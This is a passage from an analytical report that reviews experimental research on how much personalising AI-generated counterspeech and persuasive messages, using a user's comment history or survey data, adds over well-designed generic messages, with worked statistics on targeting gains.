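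The scores went wrong partly because several of them used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that two texts share. A reply got credit for relevance if it repeated words from the toxic comment, for diversity if it differed from the model's other replies, and for adaptation if it differed from the baseline's reply. One fine-tuned version answered a rant about Obama and the letters B and S with "I think you're confusing 'BS' with 'BS'." This reply is meaningless, but it would score well because it is short, easy to read, full of the user's own words and unlike anything the baseline would write. The unmodified model's courteous paragraphs lost points for resembling one another, although raters seem to have valued their recognisable moderator's tone.

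Replacing ROUGE with other standard measures didn't help. With BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, the automatic ranking matched that of the raters who saw context on only 3 of the 21 pairs. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) also reports no statistically significant link between four such measures and human ratings of counterspeech for relevance, factuality, cogency and correctness. A claim that personalised replies are better therefore carries little weight if it depends only on such measures.

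### Other ways to fit a reply to its reader

A comment history also shows a model how a person writes, so a bot might copy that style to build rapport. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, now a very old model, the past comments of r/science users and asked it to write each user's next comment. It matched their sentence structure and formality fairly well, but its comments were angrier and less joyful than theirs. A bot that mimicked Sam this way would reply to Sam's insult with something angrier. In the ratings that Cima and colleagues collected, mainly angry replies were significantly less persuasive than the rest, and replies expressing trust or anticipation did best. Joyful replies also did poorly, perhaps because cheerfulness seems out of place in a quarrel.

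Matching the user's reading level is less intrusive. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) tested three models newer than Llama 2 and found that their counterspeech generally required college-level reading. Replies written with the help of campaigners averaged about 25 words and read at roughly an eighth-grade level. The models' replies to the same messages ran from about 50 to over 120 words, depending on the model and prompt. Asking for compassion made them even longer but easier to read.

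In *Speaking at the Right Level*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2025) wrote replies to health misinformation for people with low, medium or high health literacy, meaning the ability to understand and use health information. They used a language model to simulate the readers, and its ratings agreed well with those of a small group of real people. Readers mostly preferred replies at their own level. With ordinary prompting, a reply written for high-literacy readers scored 0.75 out of 1 with them but only 0.55 with low-literacy readers.

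Those figures are strong evidence against writing for experts, but much weaker evidence for profiling readers. If the three groups are equally large, giving each group the reply written for it yields an average score of about 0.75, compared with 0.74 for giving everyone the medium version. With the team's specially trained model, the gap between matched replies and the best single version was larger, about 0.04. To get even that gain, a bot would have to guess Sam's health literacy correctly, which a plainly written reply doesn't require. Staab and colleagues found that education was among the attributes GPT-4 inferred least well.

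Everyone else in the thread will also see the bot's reply to Sam. *Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied such bystanders. Its participants, who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent in public discussions, read hateful posts with replies from a bot that used eight strategies. Appeals to reason worked relatively well, especially in a positive tone, and strategies had less effect when they didn't suit the context. Participants found the bot credible but its reasoning shallow. Poor replies discouraged some of them from joining in and prompted others to step in themselves. These findings favour adapting a reply to the conversation. Personalising it to Sam could even make it less convincing to everyone else, since an example about toddlers might puzzle readers who haven't seen Sam's other posts.

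### How much weight the ratings can bear

The raters in the main experiment hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.004. Two raters gave the same score about 29% of the time, compared with 20% if they had picked at random from a five-point scale. Cima and colleagues suggest that people may want different things from a reply, which would be a further reason to personalise. Careless clicking would also produce these numbers, although the team excluded people who rushed or failed control questions. Averaging such noisy ratings over more than 2,000 people can still reveal a difference between versions, but a study this large can detect small effects, so a statistically significant difference need not be a big one.

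The choice of replies adds more uncertainty. Raters saw only 20 replies from each version. The team selected these separately for each version, so the versions may not have answered the same toxic comments, and some could have had an advantage from easier ones. The team also removed every reply above the toxicity threshold, so the raters never saw the fine-tuned models' most toxic replies.

All 128 toxic comments came from discussions of US politics, two-thirds of them (85) from a single forum, r/politics. Most of the 128 were obscene or insulting, and few were threats. A bot responding to health misinformation or a quarrel in a support group might need quite different context.

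The experiment also used Llama 2, which is more than three years old and was small even for its time. The team repeated the automatic evaluation with a newer small model, Qwen3-8B, which did better on some measures and worse on others, but no human raters judged its replies. Today's leading models would probably make much better use of ten past comments. They would also write much better generic replies, so the experiment can't show whether the gap between personalised and generic replies has grown or shrunk.

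The largest uncertainty is how the people who wrote the toxic comments would have reacted, since none of them saw the replies. Such reactions are harder to collect, but *Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to find 5,723 cases on Reddit in which someone had answered a hateful comment with counterspeech and the conversation had continued. The hateful commenter stayed away in 33% of cases, came back with more hate in 20%, and came back without it in 47%. Those who returned without hate had more often received replies with words of respect, and those who returned with hate had more often received aggressive ones. This doesn't prove that respect works, because milder users may attract kinder replies. But a reply that impresses onlookers may still bring its target back angrier, which a rating would miss. In a field experiment by Bär and colleagues, replies that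 an AI had tailored to the hateful post increased toxicity.

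## When can tailoring a message help at all?

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. It isn't enough for some people to be easier to persuade than others. Suppose a reminder of the forum's rules calms Sam a lot and another user a little, while a joke works less well on both. The bot should send both of them the reminder, and learning more about either of them wouldn't change that.

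Cresci and colleagues base their proposal on evidence that people react differently to the same measure. This evidence doesn't show whether a different measure would suit some of them better. The case for tailoring is stronger where a message makes some people worse, because the bot could then do better by leaving those people alone.

### The targeting gain

Let *τᵢ*(*m*) be the persuasive effect of message *m* on person *i*. If the bot knew every one of these effects, the targeting gain would be:

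averageᵢ [ maxₘ *τᵢ*(*m*) ] − maxₘ [ averageᵢ *τᵢ*(*m*) ]

The most that tailoring can add is the difference between two averages. The first is the average effect when each person gets the message that moves them most. The second is the average effect when everyone gets the single message that works best overall. The difference can't be negative, and it is zero if one message is best for everybody. A real bot has to predict which message suits each person, and can do worse than the best single message.

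Researchers can't measure *τᵢ* for one person, because Sam can't both read a reply and not read it, so they estimate effects for groups. Suppose two groups are the same size. Message A moves group 1 by 5 points and group 2 by 3, while message B moves group 1 by 3 and group 2 by 4.

| Who gets what | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Everyone gets B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
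| A or B at random | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Each group gets its better message | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Each group gets its worse message | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best single message is A, with an average of 4. Perfect targeting yields 4.5, so the targeting gain is 0.5 points.

If the bot guesses each person's group correctly with probability *q*, people in group 1 move by an average of 3 + 2*q* points, because they move by 5 when it is right and 3 when it is wrong. People in group 2 move by an average of 3 + *q*. Across both groups, targeting yields 3 + 1.5*q*, which is more than the 4 points from sending A to everyone only if *q* is above two-thirds. A bot that is right 60% of the time would therefore do better to send A to everyone. At 85% accuracy, targeting yields 4.275, a little over half of the possible gain.

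The threshold is high because sending B to someone in group 1 loses 2 points, while sending it to someone in group 2 gains only 1. The bot should therefore send B only to people who are more than twice as likely to be in group 2 as in group 1. Such people are harder to identify when group 2 is small. If it contains 10% of people, sending A to everyone yields 4.8 and perfect targeting yields 4.9. A bot that is right 85% of the time would yield about 4.6, because most of the people it placed in group 2 would belong to group 1, as with the gambling guesses earlier.

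The table also shows that the benefit of targeting depends on what it is compared with. Perfect targeting beats the best single message by 0.5 points, a random choice by 0.75 and deliberate mismatching by 1.5. Research on targeting uses all three comparisons. For example, *Supplementary Information to Does Micro-targeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) defines the effect of targeting relative to randomly assigned adverts, which are easier to beat than the best single advert.

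Choosing A over B for everyone is also worth 0.5 points, as much as perfect targeting adds, and it requires testing but no personal data. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners judge adverts by their own reactions and misjudge how people unlike them will respond. An operator who has never tested the bot's generic replies may therefore find it easier to improve them through testing than to profile Sam.

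### How much targeting gained in political advertising

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues estimated how much more persuasive political adverts become with microtargeting, which uses detailed data about voters to choose which message each one sees. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people in the first phase either watched one of many video adverts about an immigration bill or universal basic income, or read only basic information about the policy. The team used the results to train a model to predict which advert would work best on whom. In the second phase, over 5,000 people saw the best advert overall, a random advert, the advert the model chose for them, or only the basic information. The second phase is important because some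 advert will always look best for a small group by luck.

Targeting adverts by one attribute, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advert. Targeting by several attributes together, such as ideology, age and moral values, added no further benefit. If the best single advert moves people by 2 points, a 70% improvement would move them by 3.4.

The benefit of targeting differed substantially between the two policies. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro targeting peril or fizzer*, targeted adverts about immigration were over twice as persuasive as the best single advert, so immigration probably accounts for most of the advantage. In a second experiment, the researchers varied which issue they raised with each person and found no evidence that this worked better than showing everyone one well-tested advert.

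Extra attributes may not have helped for two reasons. Party may already have captured most of the disagreement about which advert is best, and finer targeting leaves less data about each kind of person. If 500 people watch an advert, splitting them by party leaves about 250 in each group, but four two-way splits leave about 31 in each of 16 groups. A statistical model can borrow information across groups, but it can't fully make up for having so few viewers in each one.

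Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found even less room for targeting. They ran 59 experiments with 34,000 respondents during the 2016 US presidential election. According to Climate Advocacy Lab's summary, the effect of real campaign adverts on views of the candidates depended little on the message, the audience or the setting. If every advert has about the same effect on everyone, targeting gains almost nothing. Voters may have held firmer views of the candidates than of an immigration bill, which would explain why Tappin and colleagues found a larger gain from targeting.

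These studies tested ways of choosing among finished adverts. A language model can write a new message for each person, and a comment history contains far more than four attributes, so the results don't rule out a larger gain from richer data. The bot would still have to learn which details matter. Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling goods can see who buys and keep improving its targeting, whereas political campaigns rarely get reliable feedback. A moderation bot is somewhere in between. It can count Sam's insults in the weeks after a reply, but it would need thousands of users like Sam to learn which reply reduced them.

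### Matching messages to people's motives

Psychologists call the general technique message matching. One form fits the message to what motivates the reader. A charity recruiting volunteers, for example, might tell someone who wants company about the chance to meet people, and someone who wants to do good about the benefit to society. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments on this motivational matching, with 206,482 participants. The average correlation between receiving a matched message and being persuaded was *r* = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22).

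A correlation of 0.20 is modest. It means that a random person who received the matched message would be more persuaded than a random person who received the comparison message about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if matching did nothing. (This assumes groups of equal size and bell-shaped scores.) Earlier meta-analyses of other kinds of matching, including several of tailored health advice, mostly found average correlations below 0.10, which corresponds to less than 56%. Those reviews mainly covered messages fitted to characteristics such as age or to beliefs about risk, which are the kinds of facts a profile of Sam would contain.

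Even the 0.20 probably overstates what a bot could achieve with Sam's history. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found larger effects when experimenters matched the message to the situation than to lasting differences between people, and when they created the motive themselves instead of measuring it. A bot can't create a motive in Sam before replying, so it has to infer one, and it will sometimes be wrong. Effects were also largest when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives, which is similar to the bottom row of the table above. An intervention bot should instead be compared with a good generic reply.

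*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) reports two experiments with American adults that tried to separate the benefit of a matched message from the harm of a mismatched one. Mismatching could reduce persuasion. Among liberals, for instance, an appeal to conservative values reduced persuasion more than an appeal to liberal values increased it. The researchers concluded that a neutral message may sometimes be the better choice.

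A bot that addresses Sam as a worried parent when Sam has no children may do worse than one that never mentions children. If a wrong guess does *k* times as much harm as a right guess does good, compared with the neutral message, the bot has to be right more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the time for tailoring to help on average. That threshold is half if the harm and benefit are equal, two-thirds if the harm is double and three-quarters if it is triple.

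### Answering a person's reasons

The tailoring described so far depends on who the person is, but a bot can also tailor a message to the reasons a person gives. Suppose Sam says that closing the road will delay ambulances. A reply tailored to Sam's identity might describe how much safer the street would be for Sam's child. One that addresses Sam's reasons would explain how ambulances will get through, and would suit anyone with the same worry.

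Tailoring a message to someone's reasons for a belief may help much more than tailoring it to their traits, because an argument that answers one objection can be useless against another. Someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave needs to know that it had a horizontal rod along the top. That fact will do little for someone whose doubts are about radiation, whatever their age or politics.

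*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested tailored replies on 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in a conversation. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. According to the study's data page, the effect occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell as well.

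This was surprising because an influential view holds that people believe conspiracy theories to meet psychological needs, such as protecting their identity or their place in a group. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* points out that facts should then be almost useless against such beliefs. If that view were right, a persuader might need to know a lot about Sam's psychology. The paper proposes instead that earlier corrections were not compelling enough or specific enough to what each person believed.

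The dialogues described as "personalized" in the 2024 study are closer to what this report calls adaptation, because the model responded to what people had just told it. It didn't need to search their past comments or guess their traits.

### Which ingredient did the work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why the dialogues worked by changing one feature at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking with GPT-4.

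| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Framed as a debate | 11.9 |
| Persuasive aim disclosed | 9.1 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing evidence and argument was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It built as much rapport as the original version, and in 91% of its opening messages it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked participants to think about people affected by the events. Attention to someone's feelings therefore did little when the model offered no facts. Some of the 3.8-point fall in belief may not have come from the conversation, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment among people who had talked about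 an unrelated subject.

The instruction removed specific facts, sources and reasoning, among other things, all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. The experiment could also reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points or more between versions, so disclosing the aim or framing the exchange as a debate could have reduced the effect by a few points without the researchers noticing.

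In another version of the study, the researchers left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated, and belief in the theory still fell by 13.3 points. This eases the worry that people whose reasons are answered may give up a particular reason but keep the belief.

The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. A single message responding to the participant's stated belief reduced that belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full dialogue. After adjustment for the control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. This matters on Reddit because a bot may get only one reply before Sam stops reading.

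The effect doesn't seem to depend on deference to a machine either. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which belief fell by a similar amount among those who thought they were talking to a human expert.

### Whether the bot needs personal data

None of these versions compared a reply to the participant's own reasons with an equally good reply to the theory in general, so the facts might have worked nearly as well without tailoring. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) came closer to making this comparison in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the American political activist Charlie Kirk, they recruited people who suspected a conspiracy. Some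 discussed their theory with a model, some read a fixed list of known facts about the event, and others talked with a model about something else.

The dialogue reduced belief in the person's own theory by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. The list seems to have reduced belief by only about a point. But the list summarised facts, while the model argued against a belief over several turns, so the gap could reflect format and purpose as well as tailoring. A single message also worked in *Just the Facts*, which makes it less likely that conversation alone explains the gap, although that experiment involved different theories.

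A cleaner experiment would give one group the best generic rebuttal of the theory they believe, another a rebuttal of their stated reasons, and a third a rebuttal of their stated reasons that also uses a personal profile. The difference between the first two groups would show how much it helps to address people's reasons, and the difference between the last two would show how much the personal data adds. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found no clear advantage for political messages fitted to people's characteristics over generic ones, which is some evidence against a large contribution from personal data.

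Identity and reasons can also overlap, since an investor's age or attitude to risk can be a reason to prefer one stock over another. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that favoured a preassigned ranking, and then rank them again. Fitting the AI's manner to a person's personality had no reliable effect on their choices. Fitting the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographics and values raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, although the recommendation and the underlying evidence stayed the same. The stocks were about equally good, so people had little reason to resist the AI's recommendation. The study also compared the tailored advice only with an unpersonalised version of the same advice, which may not have been the most persuasive generic advice available.

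Personal data are therefore most likely to help when they bear on the decision itself. Sam's overdraft is relevant to a question about loans, but not to whether ambulances can get through. Sam's history might also include the reasons for Sam's view. If Sam explained the worry about ambulances in the same forum last week, the bot could answer it without waiting for Sam to repeat it. The bot would need only the forum's discussion of the road to do this, not Sam's comments about sleep or debt.

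## How much does personalisation add in controlled experiments?

The most precise estimate comes from three large experiments on British political issues. Conversations with an AI that had no information about the person moved people by 8.5 points, and giving the AI that information added 0.43 points. Some smaller studies report much larger gains, and others report losses. Much of this apparent conflict arises because researchers have compared personalised AI messages with different things, including human persuaders, messages fitted to the wrong person, and generic messages from the same AI. An operator deciding whether a bot should read a user's history needs the comparison with generic messages from the same AI.

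### Personalised AI against human debaters

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known figure on this subject, an 81.2% increase in the odds of agreeing with a personalised AI. In the study, 900 people took part in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In half of the debates, one side received six facts about its opponent from a survey: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to choose arguments more likely to convince that person.

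The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with these six facts to a human without them. Two things differ between those debates, namely who is arguing and what they know. To isolate the effect of the personal data, GPT-4 with the facts has to be compared with GPT-4 without them. Generic GPT-4 raised the odds of agreement by 21.9% over the same human baseline, which was not a significant difference. Dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of the data:

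1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The *Author Correction* (2026) reports that personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The article originally reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. Since the interval includes zero, the debates don't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. They don't rule out a large benefit either, since there were only 150 debates of each kind.

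The article also expresses the 81.2% as a win rate. When personalised GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 / (1 + 1.812)). The same conversion gives personalised GPT-4 a win rate of about 60% against generic GPT-4, with an interval from 49% to 69%.

Later papers have sometimes misstated or omitted the baseline. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, list the team's earlier working paper among studies in which people rated personalised AI content as more persuasive than generic content. But the headline result of that working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), also came from a comparison with human debaters. It gave the increase as 81.7%, based on 820 participants, which is why both 81.7% and 81.2% are in circulation. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health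 chatbots* quotes the 81.2% without its baseline, although it mentions a human opponent when it gives the win rate. Until September 2026, the article that reported 81.2% also stated that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the generic version, so readers had some excuse for taking the figure as proof that personal data works.

Other details of the debates make the figure hard to apply to a bot. Most kinds of debate tended to push people further towards the side they had argued, and the only exception was debate with personalised GPT-4. Part of its advantage over humans may therefore come from how poorly debates between strangers persuade people. Human opponents who received the six facts did no better than those who didn't. GPT-4's writing was also very similar with and without the facts on the features the researchers measured, such as tone and analytical language. If the facts helped,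 they probably did so by changing which arguments GPT-4 chose.

Research comparing AI with humans provides little evidence about personalisation more generally. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 such comparisons and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Only one of the 12, from Salvi and colleagues' debates, involved a personalised AI.

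### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Early studies that compared AI messages with one another seemed to disagree. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that personalised messages from ChatGPT had more influence than non-personalised ones. In one of their experiments, people rated political messages as more persuasive when these fitted their own ideology, and were willing to give more money to politicians who used them. The effect on money was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in a person's liberalism (a typical difference between two people) went with about $2 more, out of $100, for a politician using liberal messages instead of conservative ones.

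That experiment compared a matching message with one meant for the other side, which is easier to beat than a good neutral message. It also measured only ratings and stated willingness to give. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also relied on ratings in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personalities.

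*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* tested three kinds of message. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words, based on up to nine facts about them from a survey, on false facts about them, or on no personal facts. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

| Issue | Fitted to the reader | Fitted to false facts | Generic |
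|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

Across all four issues, messages correctly fitted to the reader did not differ significantly from generic ones, while generic messages were significantly more persuasive than those based on false facts about the reader. On NATO, the correctly fitted message was 4.66 points more persuasive than the one based on false facts, but 2.75 points less persuasive than the generic message. Comparing only the two fitted messages would have made personalisation appear to work well.

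The earlier threshold for how often a bot must guess correctly before tailoring helps, *k*/(*k* + 1), assumes that a correct guess improves on a neutral message. In these results, correctly fitted messages averaged 1.37 points below the generic one. If that reflects the true difference, tailoring would have made the messages worse even with a perfectly accurate profile.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4's fitted messages may also have reflected wrong assumptions about what different groups believe, or stereotypes that put people off. Someone who tells Sam that "as a busy parent, you'll want safer streets" assumes that Sam thinks like an average parent. Participants were also 3 percentage points more likely to identify the fitted messages as AI-written, although most found all the messages broadly suited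 to readers like themselves.

Teeny and Matz objected that these results don't prove AI personalisation ineffective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed, and said that their results might be a lower bound because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. Teeny and Matz also argue that fitting a message to a trait is pointless if the trait doesn't matter to the person, and that personality or moral values should work better than demographics. If they are right, a comment history could help because it may show what someone cares about. But each extra fact of the kind used in the experiment added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero, and messages based on nine facts did not significantly outperform those based on one.

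*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two more experiments with GPT-4, on immigration and on schools, with about 3,700 American participants in total. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's starting position. Participants read a generic message, read a message based on their survey answers, or had a six-turn conversation in one of two styles. All four approaches moved opinion, by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, and neither the personalised messages nor the conversations clearly beat the generic message. The researchers also summarised and compared the main arguments in the messages, and found that the personalised and generic messages differed in presentation but made much the same arguments. This may be why personalising achieved so little.

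The experiments ran in May 2024 and the paper appeared a year later. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) presented the findings as recent in April 2026. The experiments are older than the large ones described next, so they don't confirm those results with newer models.

Personalisation can also look effective when every participant receives it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots used people's stated political preferences. A post hoc analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. But when the team ran a fourth experiment that included a group whose chatbot didn't personalise, they found no significant difference between the groups.

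### The largest comparison so far

Hackenburg and colleagues published three experiments in *Science* in December 2025, with enough participants to detect a small effect. British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers tested three ways of using personal information.

The simplest method added the person's initial opinion, from 0 to 100, and their own short explanation of it to the model's prompt. The second trained models on persuasive conversations accompanied by this information and nine facts about each person, such as age and political party. The third used a reward model, which is a separate model that scores possible replies. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model predicted would persuade the person most.

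Averaged over all methods and experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. That is about 5% of the 8.5-point effect without personalisation. The two highest individual estimates, 0.89 and 0.94 points, came from openly available models whose replies a personalised reward model had selected. The individual estimates are much less certain than the average, and for one group of commercial models the interval reached 2.17 points.

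| Change to the AI | Extra persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Adding personal information | 0.43 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, in commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, in openly available models | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
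| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The instruction to supply facts added more than five times as much as personal information, and an operator can give it without knowing anything about Sam. But with this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. An operator who replaces profiling with more facts would therefore need to check them.

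The small gain from personalisation is consistent with the null results in smaller studies. The researchers behind *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* designed their study to detect differences of 2 points or more. Because the sample needed grows with the square of the precision required, detecting 0.43 points with the same design would take about 22 times as many people:

(2 / 0.43)² ≈ 22

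A study with a few hundred participants has almost no chance of detecting a gain that small. If it does find a statistically significant gain on a political question, the estimate is probably too high. The interval from Salvi and colleagues' debates is also wide enough to include a very small benefit.

The targeting gain defined earlier compares tailoring with the best single message, but the 0.43 points come from comparing conversations with and without personal information. Each conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies chosen at random, so the generic ones included strategies that worked poorly, such as reframing an issue in moral terms. An operator would instead use the best strategy for everyone, and adding personal information to it might gain less than 0.43 points.

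In other respects, the design may have understated what personal data can do. The reward model chose between replies written under the same strategy, so the system never used personal data to choose the strategy itself, such as statistics for one person and a story for another. The generic AI could also learn about people as they talked, so the estimate shows what personal data adds when people can explain themselves. A bot that replies to Sam only once on Reddit can't learn this way, and might benefit more from having Sam's reasons in advance.

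The researchers describe the gain as small but real, and point out that small effects can matter at scale. This is true for a campaign that reaches millions of people, but it applies equally to improving the generic message, which raises fewer privacy concerns. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of AI that secretly adapts to people's bodily signals, also notes that large studies have found little benefit from microtargeting over strong generic prompts.

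### Donations, budgets and investments

Personalisation may have less effect on political opinions, because people have often heard the main arguments before. Several studies from 2026 tested it on other kinds of decisions, with mixed results.

Caffier and colleagues tested appeals for donations to real cancer charities in two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. Each participant saw six short social media posts and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were written to suit the participant's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were written to suit a very different person. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

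Wrongly personalised posts did worse in the first experiment, and correctly personalised posts did better in the second. Neither effect appeared clearly in both experiments, so the study doesn't establish how large or reliable either one is. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than the human-written posts in both experiments.

The penalty probably exaggerates the harm of an ordinary mistake, because the false profiles in this experiment were designed to clash with the reader. An ordinary profile of Sam might get Sam's income wrong but age and politics right. However, the posts only had to suit a broad group of readers, and a reply that wrongly refers to a particular illness or debt could offend someone far more than a charity post with the wrong tone. The stakes were also tiny, and money given to one charity couldn't go to the others, so the experiment mainly shows which of the competing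 appeals people preferred.

Yazan and colleagues found that personalisation could reduce persuasion even when the information was correct. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city's plan for flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. They then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, which argued against the experts' assessment. Some versions of the assistant said they would use the participant's background to explain the matter, then drew analogies with the person's job, studies or hobbies. Some were also warm, with greetings, praise and emojis.

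The plain assistant, which was neither personalised nor warm, reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Making it either personalised or warm weakened the effect. Doing both restored the effect but didn't make it stronger than the plain version's. People's decisions didn't differ between versions in this way. With every version, most people who had initially approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

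In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, participants were much more likely to reconsider when the arguments were fitted to their demographics and values. Personalisation also roughly doubled the odds that they would move further towards the AI's recommendation (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). These participants also noticed the personalisation, so its visibility alone doesn't explain the different results.

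A more likely explanation is that personal data help mainly when they are relevant to the decision, as an investor's values are. An accountant's training gives them no particular reason to oppose flood barriers, and an analogy with bookkeeping may only distract from the argument. However, the two studies differed in their tasks and what they measured, and Rahman and colleagues had only 60 people in each of four groups, so their estimate is too imprecise to apply to other decisions.

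The personalised AI had more influence on Rahman and colleagues' participants, and they reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. Asking people whether they like or trust a bot is therefore a poor way to find out whether personalising it has changed their decisions. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment expertise seemed more susceptible to the AI's advice, though that result needs confirming.

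### Assistants that remember

A single conversation may be too short for personal information to make much difference. An assistant that remembers its users could learn what matters to them, and they might come to rely on it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied this over five consecutive days, still much shorter than the months or years people spend with an assistant.

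The Google DeepMind team had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes each day. One version of the AI kept no information between sessions. Another received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and a third received a description based on a long survey about their life, personality and habits. Everyone completed the survey, so the groups differed in the information the AI had, not in the questions people had been asked.

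Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mainly from talking to it repeatedly rather than from personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and the effects differed between the two ways of personalising. The experiment also found that seeking advice from an AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek it from other people.

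These results don't measure how much memory helps an AI change someone's mind. The assistants gave advice on topics that the researchers had chosen, and had no position to argue for. The study was also designed to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, that would be 7.5 points, far more than the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found. By the last day, the assistant with memory had summaries of only four earlier conversations.

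Akbulut and colleagues also describe a longer-term trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which some chatbots had access to earlier conversations. This did not make the chatbots more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health, but it did make people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. If people take advice more readily from friends, memory could increase an assistant's influence, though neither study tested this. A nine-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot would not show such an effect.

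### How far the results apply to a comment history

Most of these experiments gave the AI a handful of survey answers, and none gave it years of someone's posts.

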